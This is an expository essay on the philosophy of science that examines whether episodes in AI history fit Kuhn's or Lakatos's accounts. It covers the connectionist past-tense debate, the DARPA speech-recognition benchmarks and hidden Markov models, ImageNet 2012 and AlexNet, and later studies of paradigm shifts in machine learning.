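Some observers saw connectionism as a revolution. *Connectionism as a Model for Second Language Acquisition Research* (Takahashi, 1997), citing a 1987 article, called it a new paradigm that signalled "a new Kuhnian revolution".

In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave a different account, in which AI had two branches from the early 1950s. One treated the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols, took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic. The other used the computer to model the brain, and relied on learning and statistics. They argued that the field had chosen the first branch too early and now faced the same choice again. They called symbolic AI a perfect example of Lakatos's degenerating programme, because it had made no theoretical progress on common sense for a decade. They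 did not predict that networks would do better, and wrote that connectionism might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried that a network would generalise sensibly only if its designer had already ruled out the generalisations people would find silly.

Hubert Dreyfus had been a critic of symbolic AI since the 1960s, so this history comes from a participant in the dispute. It also makes the two branches look more distinct than they were. Pinker and Prince's theory, for example, combined a rule with an associative memory, so it belongs to neither branch. But the Dreyfuses' main point, that researchers could almost abandon a branch for fifteen years and then revive it, fits Lakatos's account of science better than Kuhn's account of 1962.

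Minsky (1990) wanted AI to use both symbolic and connectionist methods, and in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* he called the choice between them "simply a wrong question". He blamed the split on the symbolic school's preference for rigid, well-defined problems, but he also accused connectionists of an ideology of their own, the hope that a network with almost no built-in structure could learn everything. Networks were good at recognising patterns and poor at reasoning towards a goal, and symbolic programs were the reverse. He thought both schools were trying to copy physics, where a few principles explain a great deal, and should have looked to biology instead, because the brain consists of many specialised parts. Patrick Winston, who introduced the essay, made the point about physics more bluntly, saying that AI has nothing like Maxwell's equations.

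Kuhn would have accepted that AI could have a paradigm even if it has no unifying laws. He mentions taxonomy as a science that can work with few general laws, or perhaps none, because botanists share collections of classified plants. AI researchers could likewise share solved problems without sharing a theory of intelligence, though in 1990 they did not yet do so.

### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* Connectionists who studied language had one. Kirov and Cotterell list thirteen later networks, published between 1991 and 2000, that took up the past tense or a similar problem in another language, often with a better code for sounds or an extra layer. The other side worked on the same verbs but did not accept the network as a solution, so the two schools shared a problem and not an exemplar.

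2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* They argued about little else, and it affected their work. Corkery and colleagues write that many linguists dismissed the whole approach after Pinker and Prince's paper, although networks were gaining ground elsewhere in cognitive science.

3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* More than in the 1960s. Both sides cared about children's errors and invented words, and each could lose on that evidence. They did not agree on whether a network that passed every such test would have explained anything.

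4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Much of it does. Finding a better code for sounds or producing a U-shape from unchanging examples is narrow enough for one article, and so was Albright and Hayes's work on the strength of rules. Systematicity was never a puzzle of this kind, because people could not agree on what a solution would look like.

5. *How do researchers treat failures?* Pinker and Prince traced many of the network's faults to "central features of connectionist ideology". Connectionists put them down to one early design and built others. For accuracy and the code for sounds, the connectionists turned out to be right.

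6. *What became of the losing side?* There was no clear loser. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and could not say who had won, though they thought the network's core ideas had spread through the study of language and turned attention to its statistics. Many linguists kept their rules. Engineers who built language software meanwhile took up the same problem of word endings for practical reasons, and Kirov and Cotterell remark that the two groups seemed not to know they were working on nearly the same thing. That is closer to the separate specialties of Kuhn's late work than to conversion.

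## Speech recognition and the arrival of shared benchmarks

While linguists and psychologists argued about "went" and "goed", engineers working on English speech recognition settled a similar argument between rules and learning within a few years. They agreed to test their programs on recordings from a common collection and count the mistakes, though they never agreed on a theory of speech. By the end of the 1980s, the leading laboratories had given up recognizers built mainly from hand-written rules. The programs that replaced them used statistical learning rather than neural networks, so they fit poorly into a history of two schools, symbolic and connectionist.

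### Pierce's letter and the projects of the 1970s

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter attacking speech recognition. He complained that people built elaborate systems without gaining any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Koch and Peterson quote him comparing the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer". Curing cancer is also Kuhn's example of a problem that is not a puzzle.

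DARPA still paid for one more large attempt in the first half of the 1970s. Allen Newell chaired the group that planned it in 1971, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. At Carnegie Mellon University, the Hearsay-I system stored its knowledge of speech as separate procedures, while the Dragon system stored it as a network of states with a probability for each step between them. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, compared their design choices and described a third system, Harpy, based on the results. Harpy kept Dragon's network, dropped the step probabilities, and followed only the few most promising paths at a time.

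Lowerre's comparison was the sort of experiment Pierce had wanted, but it took place inside one laboratory. Harpy met DARPA's targets, but the agency let the programme end. Funding for the field stayed scarce until the mid-1980s.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The recognizer cuts the speech into short slices and gives each slice a code for its sound. The states are hidden because the program has only the codes and must infer which states probably produced them.

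Suppose there are only two codes, N for a noisy slice and T for a tone, and two states. The hiss state produces N with probability 0.8 and T with probability 0.2. The vowel state produces N with probability 0.1 and T with probability 0.9. The model for "say" starts in the hiss state and ends in the vowel state, and the model for "ace" does the reverse. After each slice, a model in its first state stays there with probability 0.6 and moves to its second state with probability 0.4, where it remains.

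If the codes are N, N, T, each word could have produced them in two ways:

| Word | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Say" | Hiss, hiss, vowel | 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.138 |
| "Say" | Hiss, vowel, vowel | 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) = 0.029 |
| "Ace" | Vowel, vowel, hiss | 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.1) × (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.0005 |
| "Ace" | Vowel, hiss, hiss | 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.8) × (1 × 0.2) = 0.0064 |

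The totals are 0.167 for "say" and 0.0069 for "ace", so "say" matches the sound better by about 24 to 1. The recognizer then multiplies each total by the probability of the word in that place. If "ace" is a hundred times more likely than "say" after "the pilot is an", it chooses "ace" by about four to one.

A training program estimates the probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough values, estimates which state produced each slice, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, point out that the training needs only a list of the words spoken, so nobody has to mark the individual sounds. They worked at BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, and their recognizer, BYBLOS, used 256 codes and took a slice every hundredth of a second.

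Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s, but for years computers were too slow and there were too few recordings to train large ones. John Makhoul, who worked on BYBLOS, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering".

### Counting the errors

In 1985 Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's speech programme on a small budget, proposed a competition. Laboratories would run their recognizers on recordings they had not used before, the most accurate would win the grant, and all of them would have to explain their methods. People came to call this the common task method, or benchmarking. Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on handwritten characters was a forerunner. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) recounts that Highleyman mailed his data to other researchers so that they could work on the same examples.

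The measure was word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with what the speaker said and counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), the missing words (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). It divides the total by the number of words spoken, *N*. Suppose someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the recognizer prints "show ships in a gulf now". It has left out "all", changed "the" to "a" and added "now", so

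word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N* = (1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 50%

although it got four of the six words, or 67 percent, right.

Even this simple count required decisions about what was an error. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes the rules that the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, drew up for DARPA. Printing "max" for "maximum" was an error. Leaving out "the" counted as much as leaving out the name of a ship, though a missing "the" usually did not change the meaning. From June 1988, confusing words that sound alike was no longer an error if the recognizer had no grammar to tell them apart. Melvyn Hunt showed by simulation that the scoring program underestimated the errors of very bad recognizers, because some of their random output matched the right words. When the true rate of insertions was 100 percent,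 the program reported 73 percent. For good recognizers the bias almost disappeared.

The benchmark rules did not specify how a recognizer should work, so engineers who thought speech followed linguistic rules and engineers who thought that idea was useless could both accept them.

### The contests of 1987 and 1988

In Koch and Peterson's account, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. It pitted a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon against BBN's hidden Markov model, which won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

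The evaluation records show that BBN and Carnegie Mellon tested their systems under different conditions. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) let each laboratory choose its own grammar and scoring software. BBN tested its system, BYBLOS, on 100 sentences from four speakers, each of whom had already recorded 600 sentences to train it. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon tested its system, ANGEL, on 100 other sentences from ten speakers it had not been trained on. Schwartz and colleagues say that recognizers make two to three times as many errors with unfamiliar speakers, so a small difference between these scores would not show which method was better. Both laboratories also tested their systems on three visiting speakers reading set scripts, but BBN first adapted BYBLOS to the speakers' voices.

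The common test developed in stages, as BBN's results for BYBLOS show. The word-pair grammar in the table lists which words may follow each word.

| Test | Test sentences | BYBLOS errors with word-pair grammar | BYBLOS errors with no grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | Separate sets for the two kinds of system | 10.1% | 35% |
| October 1987 | Two sets with 100 sentences in common | 7.5% | 32% |
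| June 1988 | One set of 300 for everyone | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| February 1989 | Separate sets again | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Carnegie Mellon had its own hidden Markov model by the time all the research groups were using the same sentences. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, writes that his group explored both knowledge engineering and statistical learning, and demonstrated its statistical system, Sphinx, in 1987. Kai-Fu Lee built Sphinx for his doctorate, and the laboratory reported its results in April 1988, two months before the first fully shared test. Sphinx could recognise speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. Lee, Hon and Hwang, in *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*, later reported a word accuracy of 96 percent with a grammar and 82 percent without.

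Some smaller details do not match either. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March 1987 workshop, names Sears as the programme's manager and calls the March test a dress rehearsal. Pallett lists four organisations in the early tests (BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI), which is inconsistent with five new teams in 1988.

Koch and Peterson are right that statistical systems displaced rule-based ones in these years. But they relied partly on memories about thirty years old, including those of Makhoul, who was on the winning side. A decisive defeat in a shared test cannot have converted Carnegie Mellon to statistical methods, because Reddy's group was already developing Sphinx, a statistical system. The prospect of such tests may have sped up the change.

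The two kinds of system also overlapped more than the story of a contest suggests. ANGEL's dictionary came from more than 150 hand-written pronunciation rules, one of which allowed for people who say "Columbia" with three syllables instead of four, but ANGEL used probabilities to match words to speech. BYBLOS had a hand-made dictionary and at first used hand-written sentence patterns as its grammar.

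The most direct evidence against the rules came from a smaller experiment. Schwartz and colleagues expected BYBLOS to do better if its dictionary included several pronunciations of each word, but it did best with one. The extra pronunciations made different words look more alike, and the hidden Markov models already captured how a sound varies with its neighbours. Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from Sphinx on BBN's advice, and the system improved dramatically. One laboratory had persuaded another with a result that both could check, much as one would expect from Kuhn's account.

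### From protoscience to monoculture

Koch and Peterson divide the history of AI into three eras and see the speech contests as the turning point. They conducted 45 interviews, worked through archives, and analysed about 90,000 papers published at 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018.

From 1956 to 1987 AI was a protoscience. It relied on what has been called organic evaluation, in which scientists judge each other's work slowly, through peer review, citation and adoption, and weigh many values at once. This method failed because AI's schools did not agree on which values mattered.

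In the second era, from 1987 to 2011, DARPA and then others moved the field to formal evaluation, which scored systems with a single number on a task chosen from outside. Researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence is. An engineer who worked on speech at the time complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was short, so people took part. The method spread from speech to language, information retrieval and vision. Besides accuracy, researchers still valued methods that were simple, easy to interpret or able to learn from few examples, and several kinds of statistical model were popular at different times.

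The third era, the monoculture, ran from 2012 to 2021. Deep networks gained more than other methods from larger datasets and faster chips, so they won the benchmarks. A researcher who needed a record score to publish was safest making small changes to the method that held the current record. Power moved to the companies that owned the data and computers. Koch and Peterson grant that this produced extraordinary progress, but think it discouraged work on methods with other strengths.

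*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson's later version of the study, describes early AI as a discipline with weak organic evaluation and puts more weight on a loop between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. But these networks are hard to understand, so it is harder to judge them in any other way, and reliance on benchmarks grows. Koch and Peterson warn that the same could happen in law, art and other sciences as AI spreads to them.

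The count of papers is better evidence for the third part of this history than for the second, because it begins in 1993, after the change in speech recognition, and none of its 14 conferences specialises in speech. In the count, papers on deep learning multiplied after 2012 while the number on other methods stayed level. Other methods therefore made up a smaller share of the total, but that does not mean that researchers stopped working on them.

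Koch and Peterson also call small gains on a benchmark normal science in Kuhn's sense, and take a large jump as the sign of a major innovation. But a large jump can come without a change in basic approach. BBN's BYBLOS halved its error rate between October 1987 and June 1988 and was still a hidden Markov model. The engineers had rewritten it for faster computers, which let them tune it properly, and had added measurements of how the sound was changing from moment to moment.

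### A third school

Hidden Markov models do not belong wholly to either the symbolic or the connectionist school. They learn from examples, as connectionist networks do, but an engineer decides in advance what the states stand for, the system moves between them as a symbolic program might, and anyone can read the probabilities. Connectionists did not share in the models' success, and by the early 2000s neural networks had again fallen out of favour, this time because other statistical methods were easier to train.

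Connectionists sometimes worked on the statistical systems. David Rumelhart, who had helped to build the past-tense network, worked with Cohen, Franco and others to add neural networks to a recognizer based on hidden Markov models, which made it both simpler and more accurate (*Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*). The statistical school also used linguistic knowledge where it helped. BBN had too few sentences to estimate how often each word follows every other, so its engineers sorted the words into classes by hand and assumed, for example, that one ship's name was as likely as another. With this grammar, the error rate on new sentences was 10 percent, compared with 22 percent for the word-pair grammar.

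Statistical learning is therefore better treated as a third school. The speech engineers disagreed about whether to write knowledge down or estimate it from data, and either approach could use a system made of explicit states. This weakens the idea that the field's history was a single contest between symbolic and connectionist AI.

Cristianini (2014) gives a Kuhnian account of AI that does not depend on dividing the field into two schools. He studied the contents of AI's longest-running conference series and argued that a field's assumptions and values are often implicit in its success stories, which show newcomers what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. A paradigm shift occurs when new stories replace the old ones, changing the field's goals, methods and expectations. On this view, AI changed when its model of success shifted from a program like MYCIN, which could explain its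 advice, to one that learned from data and did well on new examples.

A success story resembles Kuhn's idea of an exemplar but can be much vaguer. People may admire MYCIN or a speech recognizer without learning how to solve anything. Hidden Markov models fit Kuhn's idea better, because researchers modeled new solutions on them. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which had worked on speech, went on to translation and treated a French sentence as an English one garbled in transmission. Its program looked for the English words most likely to have produced the French, much as a recognizer looks for the words most likely to have produced a sound. This resembles Huygens's use of Galileo's pendulum more closely than anything shared by symbolic AI and connectionism does.

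### Can a scoring rule stand in for a paradigm?

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a measure, and a public ranking. By itself, a score measures how a program did on those test examples. Inferring how it would do on new examples of the same kind requires further assumptions. It is enough if the test examples are independent of the program, are drawn randomly and independently from the cases of interest, and are numerous enough. Broader conclusions, such as that a field is making progress, require even more assumptions.

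The early speech tests met these conditions poorly. BBN had written the sentences and both laboratories had the whole list, and Pallett noted that some grammars therefore fitted the test sentences in advance. For the October 1987 test, the organisers deliberately reused 40 sentences on which BYBLOS had made mistakes. The March test of BYBLOS had only 832 words. If errors were independent, an error rate of 10 percent on that many words would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and with only four speakers the true uncertainty was larger. BYBLOS had an error rate of 1.8 percent with two speakers from BBN and 10.1 percent with the four official speakers, probably in part because BBN's people spoke more carefully. When people at a naval laboratory made up their own sentences, the word-pair grammar did not allow most of those sentences.

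Yet the method worked. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that word error rates fell by more than a factor of five in a decade. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules for using test data and made progress anyway. He explains that rankings mostly stay the same across datasets even when scores change. The evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers trained the same designs on very different collections of pictures and found that they ranked in the same order. If speech was similar, the tests of the 1980s could have shown which of two recognizers was better, provided both took the same test, even if they were poor at measuring how good each one was.

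A ranking can therefore serve some of the functions of a paradigm. It defines a problem and sets a standard by which rival researchers agree to be judged. But a mature paradigm in Kuhn's sense also provides clues to the solution. A scoring rule provides none, and speech engineers got theirs from the hidden Markov model. In Kuhn's account, a new paradigm usually brings new standards, but speech engineers kept counting word errors after deep networks replaced hidden Markov models as the exemplar. The two generations of engineers could therefore compare their results directly, with little sign of incommensurability.

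The benchmark made systems easy to compare, but the funder chose the problem, and word error rate doesn't measure whether a system explains how speech works. Linguists who wanted an explanation had not lost the argument by Pinker and Prince's standards, but DARPA no longer asked competitors for an explanation.

### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* In speech recognition there was. BBN, Carnegie Mellon and Lincoln Laboratory were all building hidden Markov models by 1988. AI as a whole had none, since people in other specialties used decision trees, support vector machines and several other kinds of model.

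2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* Speech engineers mostly stopped. They could disagree about what language is without changing what they did the next day, like the electricians who disagreed over Symmer's two fluids.

3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* They did from 1988, more fully than in any of the earlier disputes. They got there with the help of money, since a laboratory that rejected the standard would have had trouble getting a grant.

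4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Very much so. One was how to adapt a recognizer to a new speaker quickly. By April 1988 BBN could do as well with two minutes of someone's speech as it had with 18 minutes under the older method.

5. *How do researchers treat failures?* They looked for the faulty part. When BYBLOS chose the wrong words, BBN's engineers made it calculate the probability of the right ones, to find out whether the search had missed a better answer. It never had. The models themselves had rated the wrong words higher, so the engineers worked on improving the models.

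6. *What became of the losing side?* Much of it converted, sometimes within the same laboratory, and some of its work survived in the dictionaries and grammars of statistical systems. There was also something like a temporary Kuhn loss. DARPA's projects of the 1970s had aimed at understanding speech, whereas the benchmark asked only for the words. In July 1987, however, BBN connected a recognizer to a separate language program, so that a user could ask a question aloud and see the answer on a map.

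## ImageNet 2012 and the switch to deep learning

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. It got about 16 percent of the pictures wrong, while the best rival entry got 26 percent wrong. Most people in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with pictures, had not expected neural networks to compete with their methods. Two years later almost every team in the contest used one.

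The winners later called this "an overdue paradigm shift". On Kuhn's account, we would expect a crisis before such a shift, and two sides that cannot agree on how to compare their work. Computer vision probably had neither in 2012.

### The contest and its leading method

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and their colleagues introduced in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid people online to check the results. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) quotes Deng recalling that sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one kind well.

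The ImageNet contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. PASCAL VOC, the established contest of the time, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, sets out the rules. Each picture has one correct label but may show several things, so a program gives five guesses and is wrong only if none of them matches. The share of pictures it gets wrong is its top-5 error. After the first year, the organisers kept the test labels secret, and entrants sent their guesses to a server.

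Six teams entered the main task in 2012. The descriptions ImageNet published with the results show that the five losing teams all built on the same method, which the Oxford team called "a conventional pipeline".

1. The program describes many small patches of the picture by lists of numbers. The usual description, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions.
2. It compares these patches with typical ones from the training pictures (Oxford used 1,024 types) and records how they differ on average. The result is a Fisher vector, which in Oxford's case had about 135,000 numbers for each kind of measurement.
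3. For each category, the program multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up. The five categories with the highest totals are its guesses. Most teams found the weights with a support vector machine, which looks for the widest possible gap between pictures of one category and all the others.

People had designed the measurements in the first step by hand, but the program learned what a leopard looks like from labelled examples rather than from written rules. The losing teams therefore belonged to statistical learning, the school that had won in speech recognition, and no team entered a symbolic system. The last step of their method is the same kind of weighted sum as the connectionist spam filter in the first section. If 2012 was a revolution, it replaced one way of learning from data with another.

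### How AlexNet worked

The Toronto team called its entry SuperVision, but it became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. The other members were Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularise backpropagation in 1986, and Ilya Sutskever. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a network that received the raw colour values of each picture and learned its own measurements. It had 60 million weights in eight layers.

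AlexNet's first five layers were convolutional, meaning that a small detector slides across the picture and applies the same weights everywhere. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and a detector multiplies the left pixel of each neighbouring pair by −1 and the right one by +1, its totals along the row are 0, 1, 0, −1. The 1 marks the place where dark turns to light, and the detector would find such an edge anywhere in the picture. The first layer had 96 detectors, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. A single unit connected to the entire picture would have needed 150,528. Later convolutional layers detected patterns in the output of earlier ones, and the last three layers connected every unit to every unit in the layer before.

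Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation date from the 1980s. More recent techniques, a big dataset and fast chips together let Krizhevsky and his colleagues train such a large one.

Earlier networks applied an S-shaped curve to each unit's total. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit with a large positive or negative total hardly responds to a change in its weights and learns slowly. AlexNet's units passed on positive totals unchanged and replaced negative ones with 0, so the row above would become 0, 1, 0, 0. In a test, a smaller network with units like AlexNet's reached the same training error six times faster than one that used the S-shaped curve.

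A network with 60 million weights can memorise 1.2 million pictures without learning anything general. To prevent this, the program trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture. It also used dropout, a method that switched off each unit in two of the layers with a probability of one half at every step, so that no unit could rely on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips developed for video games.

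### Why the winning error is sometimes 15.3 and sometimes 16.4 percent

The team submitted more than one version, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues report how each step changed the result.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| The same five, averaged with two that first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 26.2% |

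Averaging helps because separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes. The last two networks had trained on 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, far more than the organisers supplied for the contest. The fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's is therefore 16.4 percent, which the organisers use in their history, while the winners give 15.3 percent in their own summary. Either figure wins the contest, since even a single network would have won by eight points. According to ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results, AlexNet did better than the runner-up on nearly all the categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

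| Year | Winning top-5 error | Deep networks among the entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | 16.4% | One team of six |
| 2013 | 11.7% | The vast majority |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Almost all |

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57 percent in 2015, below a trained person's rate of roughly 5 percent, and to 2.25 percent in 2017. The organisers then retired the task.

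### Was there a crisis before 2012?

The losing teams were improving a shared method in small steps and expected to continue, and their own descriptions do not read like those of people in a crisis. The Amsterdam team reported an error about 8 percent lower than that of its previous year's system. A joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA reported a gain of about 2 percent from better training.

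The best Fisher-vector system had an error of 25.8 percent in 2011 and 26.2 percent in 2012, which looks like a plateau in hindsight. But the organisers changed 90 of the categories between the two years, so the figures are not strictly comparable. One flat year is also far shorter than the centuries that astronomers spent on Ptolemy's system.

Vision researchers also showed little interest in neural networks. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers believed people had to design such a system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. This account comes from the winners, but The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning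 for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* also describes the vision community as fairly sceptical until AlexNet won.

In his Postscript, Kuhn does not require a crisis before a revolution. Graphics processors and, in a way, ImageNet were outside instruments of the kind that can start a crisis, but vision researchers never went through a period of doubt while they looked for something better. The same results showed them that their method was inferior and what would replace it.

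Constant's presumptive anomaly fits better, at least for the winners. Like the jet engineers he studied, Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected the current method to reach its limits, because they thought hand-designed methods would not keep improving with more data and computing power as learned ones would. The engineers could calculate roughly where the trouble would begin, but the Toronto group had no theory that let it do this. It gave its fullest statement of the argument five years after it won.

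### Types of model as guides to research

Dotan and Milli, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Berkeley, argue that machine learning is organised around types of model, such as neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees. Researchers commit to a type because of a striking success, which they take as a sign that it will do well on other problems. This commitment shapes their work in three ways.

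- It affects which problems they choose. Deep networks were weak at logical and causal reasoning, so people committed to them worked on making networks better at it, although other types of model already did it well.
- It narrows the search for solutions. A researcher whose network fails will change the number of layers or the curve applied to each unit before she tries a different type of model.
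- It creates demand for particular tools. Google and Facebook wrote software for building networks, and chip makers designed hardware for training them, which made networks easier for the next person to use.

Much of this resembles Kuhn's normal science. Dotan and Milli also see a likeness to Lakatos's research programmes, because people whose network does badly can blame too little data or computing power and keep the network. But they point out that a type of model is not a theory. Newton's followers defended three laws about how bodies move, whereas a convolutional network is not a claim about the world. People may have theories about which type of model will succeed, but those theories are separate from the model itself.

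This difference matters more for Lakatos than for Kuhn. Lakatos's hard core must consist of claims that people can defend, such as one about what intelligence is, but Dotan and Milli think that most machine-learning researchers now care about performance and only loosely about brains. Kuhn's exemplar can be any solved problem that others learn to copy. AlexNet qualifies, and researchers can copy it without a theory of vision.

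### Does the choice of test decide the winner?

The more contentious part of Dotan and Milli's argument is their explanation of why the ImageNet victory persuaded the field when earlier wins by neural networks had not. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer-vision contests with networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but few people changed course. Dotan and Milli argue that the response to ImageNet was different because researchers also changed their minds about how to measure progress.

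1. Types of model respond differently to data and computing power. Suppose that one method gets 35 percent of pictures wrong when it has 50 examples of each category and 26 percent wrong when it has 1,000, while another improves from 60 percent to 16. (These figures are invented.) The first is better with few examples and the second with many.
2. Any test fixes these conditions. ImageNet supplied over a million pictures and gave no credit for using fewer, or for needing less computing power.
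3. Deep networks do best under exactly these conditions.
4. Someone who takes ImageNet as the measure of progress has therefore already favoured deep networks.

They compare this to a choice between Newton's early optics, which concentrated on refraction, and Huygens's, which concentrated on interference. An experiment on refraction would favour Newton only for people who had already decided that refraction was the important problem. They note that the computing power behind the leading networks doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. They add that the preference increases energy use, reduces privacy and gives more power to the few companies that can afford it, and that error rates measure none of these effects.

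Dotan and Milli conclude that types of model are incommensurable in Kuhn's methodological sense, in which the two sides disagree about which problems matter and what counts as success. They drop his semantic and perceptual senses (different meanings for the same words, and different worlds) because building a model does not commit anyone to a special language for describing the world. Researchers using Fisher vectors and those using neural networks, for example, understood "top-5 error" the same way.

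### The reply from the speed of conversion

Unlike the astronomers of Copernicus's time, vision researchers switched within a year or two. That speed is hard to explain if the two sides lacked a common standard. The Oxford team is the clearest case. Its 2012 entry, a Fisher-vector system, had an error of 27.0 percent. In 2014 two of its members, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, entered networks of up to 19 layers. They came second in naming objects, with an error of 7.3 percent, and first in locating them.

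The deep learning team won in 2012 on a test it had not chosen, and by every standard the losing teams had accepted in advance. The organisers had fixed the amount of data two years before a deep network entered, and the statistical teams had competed and won under these conditions. Graphics processors were available to everyone, and the Amsterdam team had used one to train a support vector machine in 2011.

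Part of Dotan and Milli's argument holds despite this reply. A test can favour one method without anybody having planned it, and researchers only hoped that success in one contest would carry over to the whole of AI. Dotan and Milli cite a 2019 conference paper for the point that researchers assumed a model that did better on ImageNet would do better on other vision tasks, though nobody had systematically checked. Hardt found that designs mostly keep their ranking from one collection of pictures to another, which makes the assumption look reasonable within vision, but this finding does not cover logic or causal reasoning.

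The reviewers who turned down LeCun's paper wanted insight into how to design a vision system, and AlexNet provided little. Vision researchers had valued both insight and accuracy, but most of them did change their standards by giving insight less weight once the gap in accuracy became large enough. This is close to Kuhn's 1969 view that good reasons for changing sides have no fixed weights. It is a weak form of incommensurability, because researchers on the losing side could measure how much accuracy they would gain by switching.

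### Planck's principle and the careers of 5,359 researchers

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up used to it. Kuhn quoted the remark in 1962, and historians call it Planck's principle. The vision teams changed their methods far too quickly for deaths among opponents to explain the switch. But a contest attracts competitive people, so the rest of the field may have switched more slowly.

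Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed a larger group of 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these people's papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each person and year, a language model compared the new papers with the person's earlier ones and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. Bao and colleagues call this score persistence. They measured success by the number of papers and by each paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

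Their statistical model compares each researcher with their own record in other years, removes effects shared by everyone in a given year, and adjusts for the number and standing of co-authors. Before 2013, persistence had no clear connection with citations. Afterwards, a researcher whose new work was ten points more similar to their old work published about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This drop in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

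Productive researchers were the slowest to adapt. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a rise of three to four points in persistence. Researchers in large or long-standing teams also changed less, while past citations made a much smaller difference. Persisting could be reasonable, because it helped researchers keep publishing.

The effect on citations is small. In Bao and his colleagues' model, persistence alone explains 0.4 percent of the variation in citation rank, and the fullest version, with all the co-author information, explains 3.1 percent. An average effect that small can be real, but it is almost no help in predicting what will happen to a particular person. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, one of whom persisted more than the other, the difference in citations was about one point and could easily have been due to chance. They also estimate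 that the declining popularity of old topics accounts for about a fifth of the penalty.

The study is also difficult to use as a test of Planck's principle because it measures persistence as similarity to one's own earlier work, so someone who had always studied neural networks would count as highly persistent. The main citation analysis covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because it includes only people who kept publishing at the two conferences. Those who stopped tended to be junior and less productive, and the study cannot show whether they took up deep learning elsewhere.

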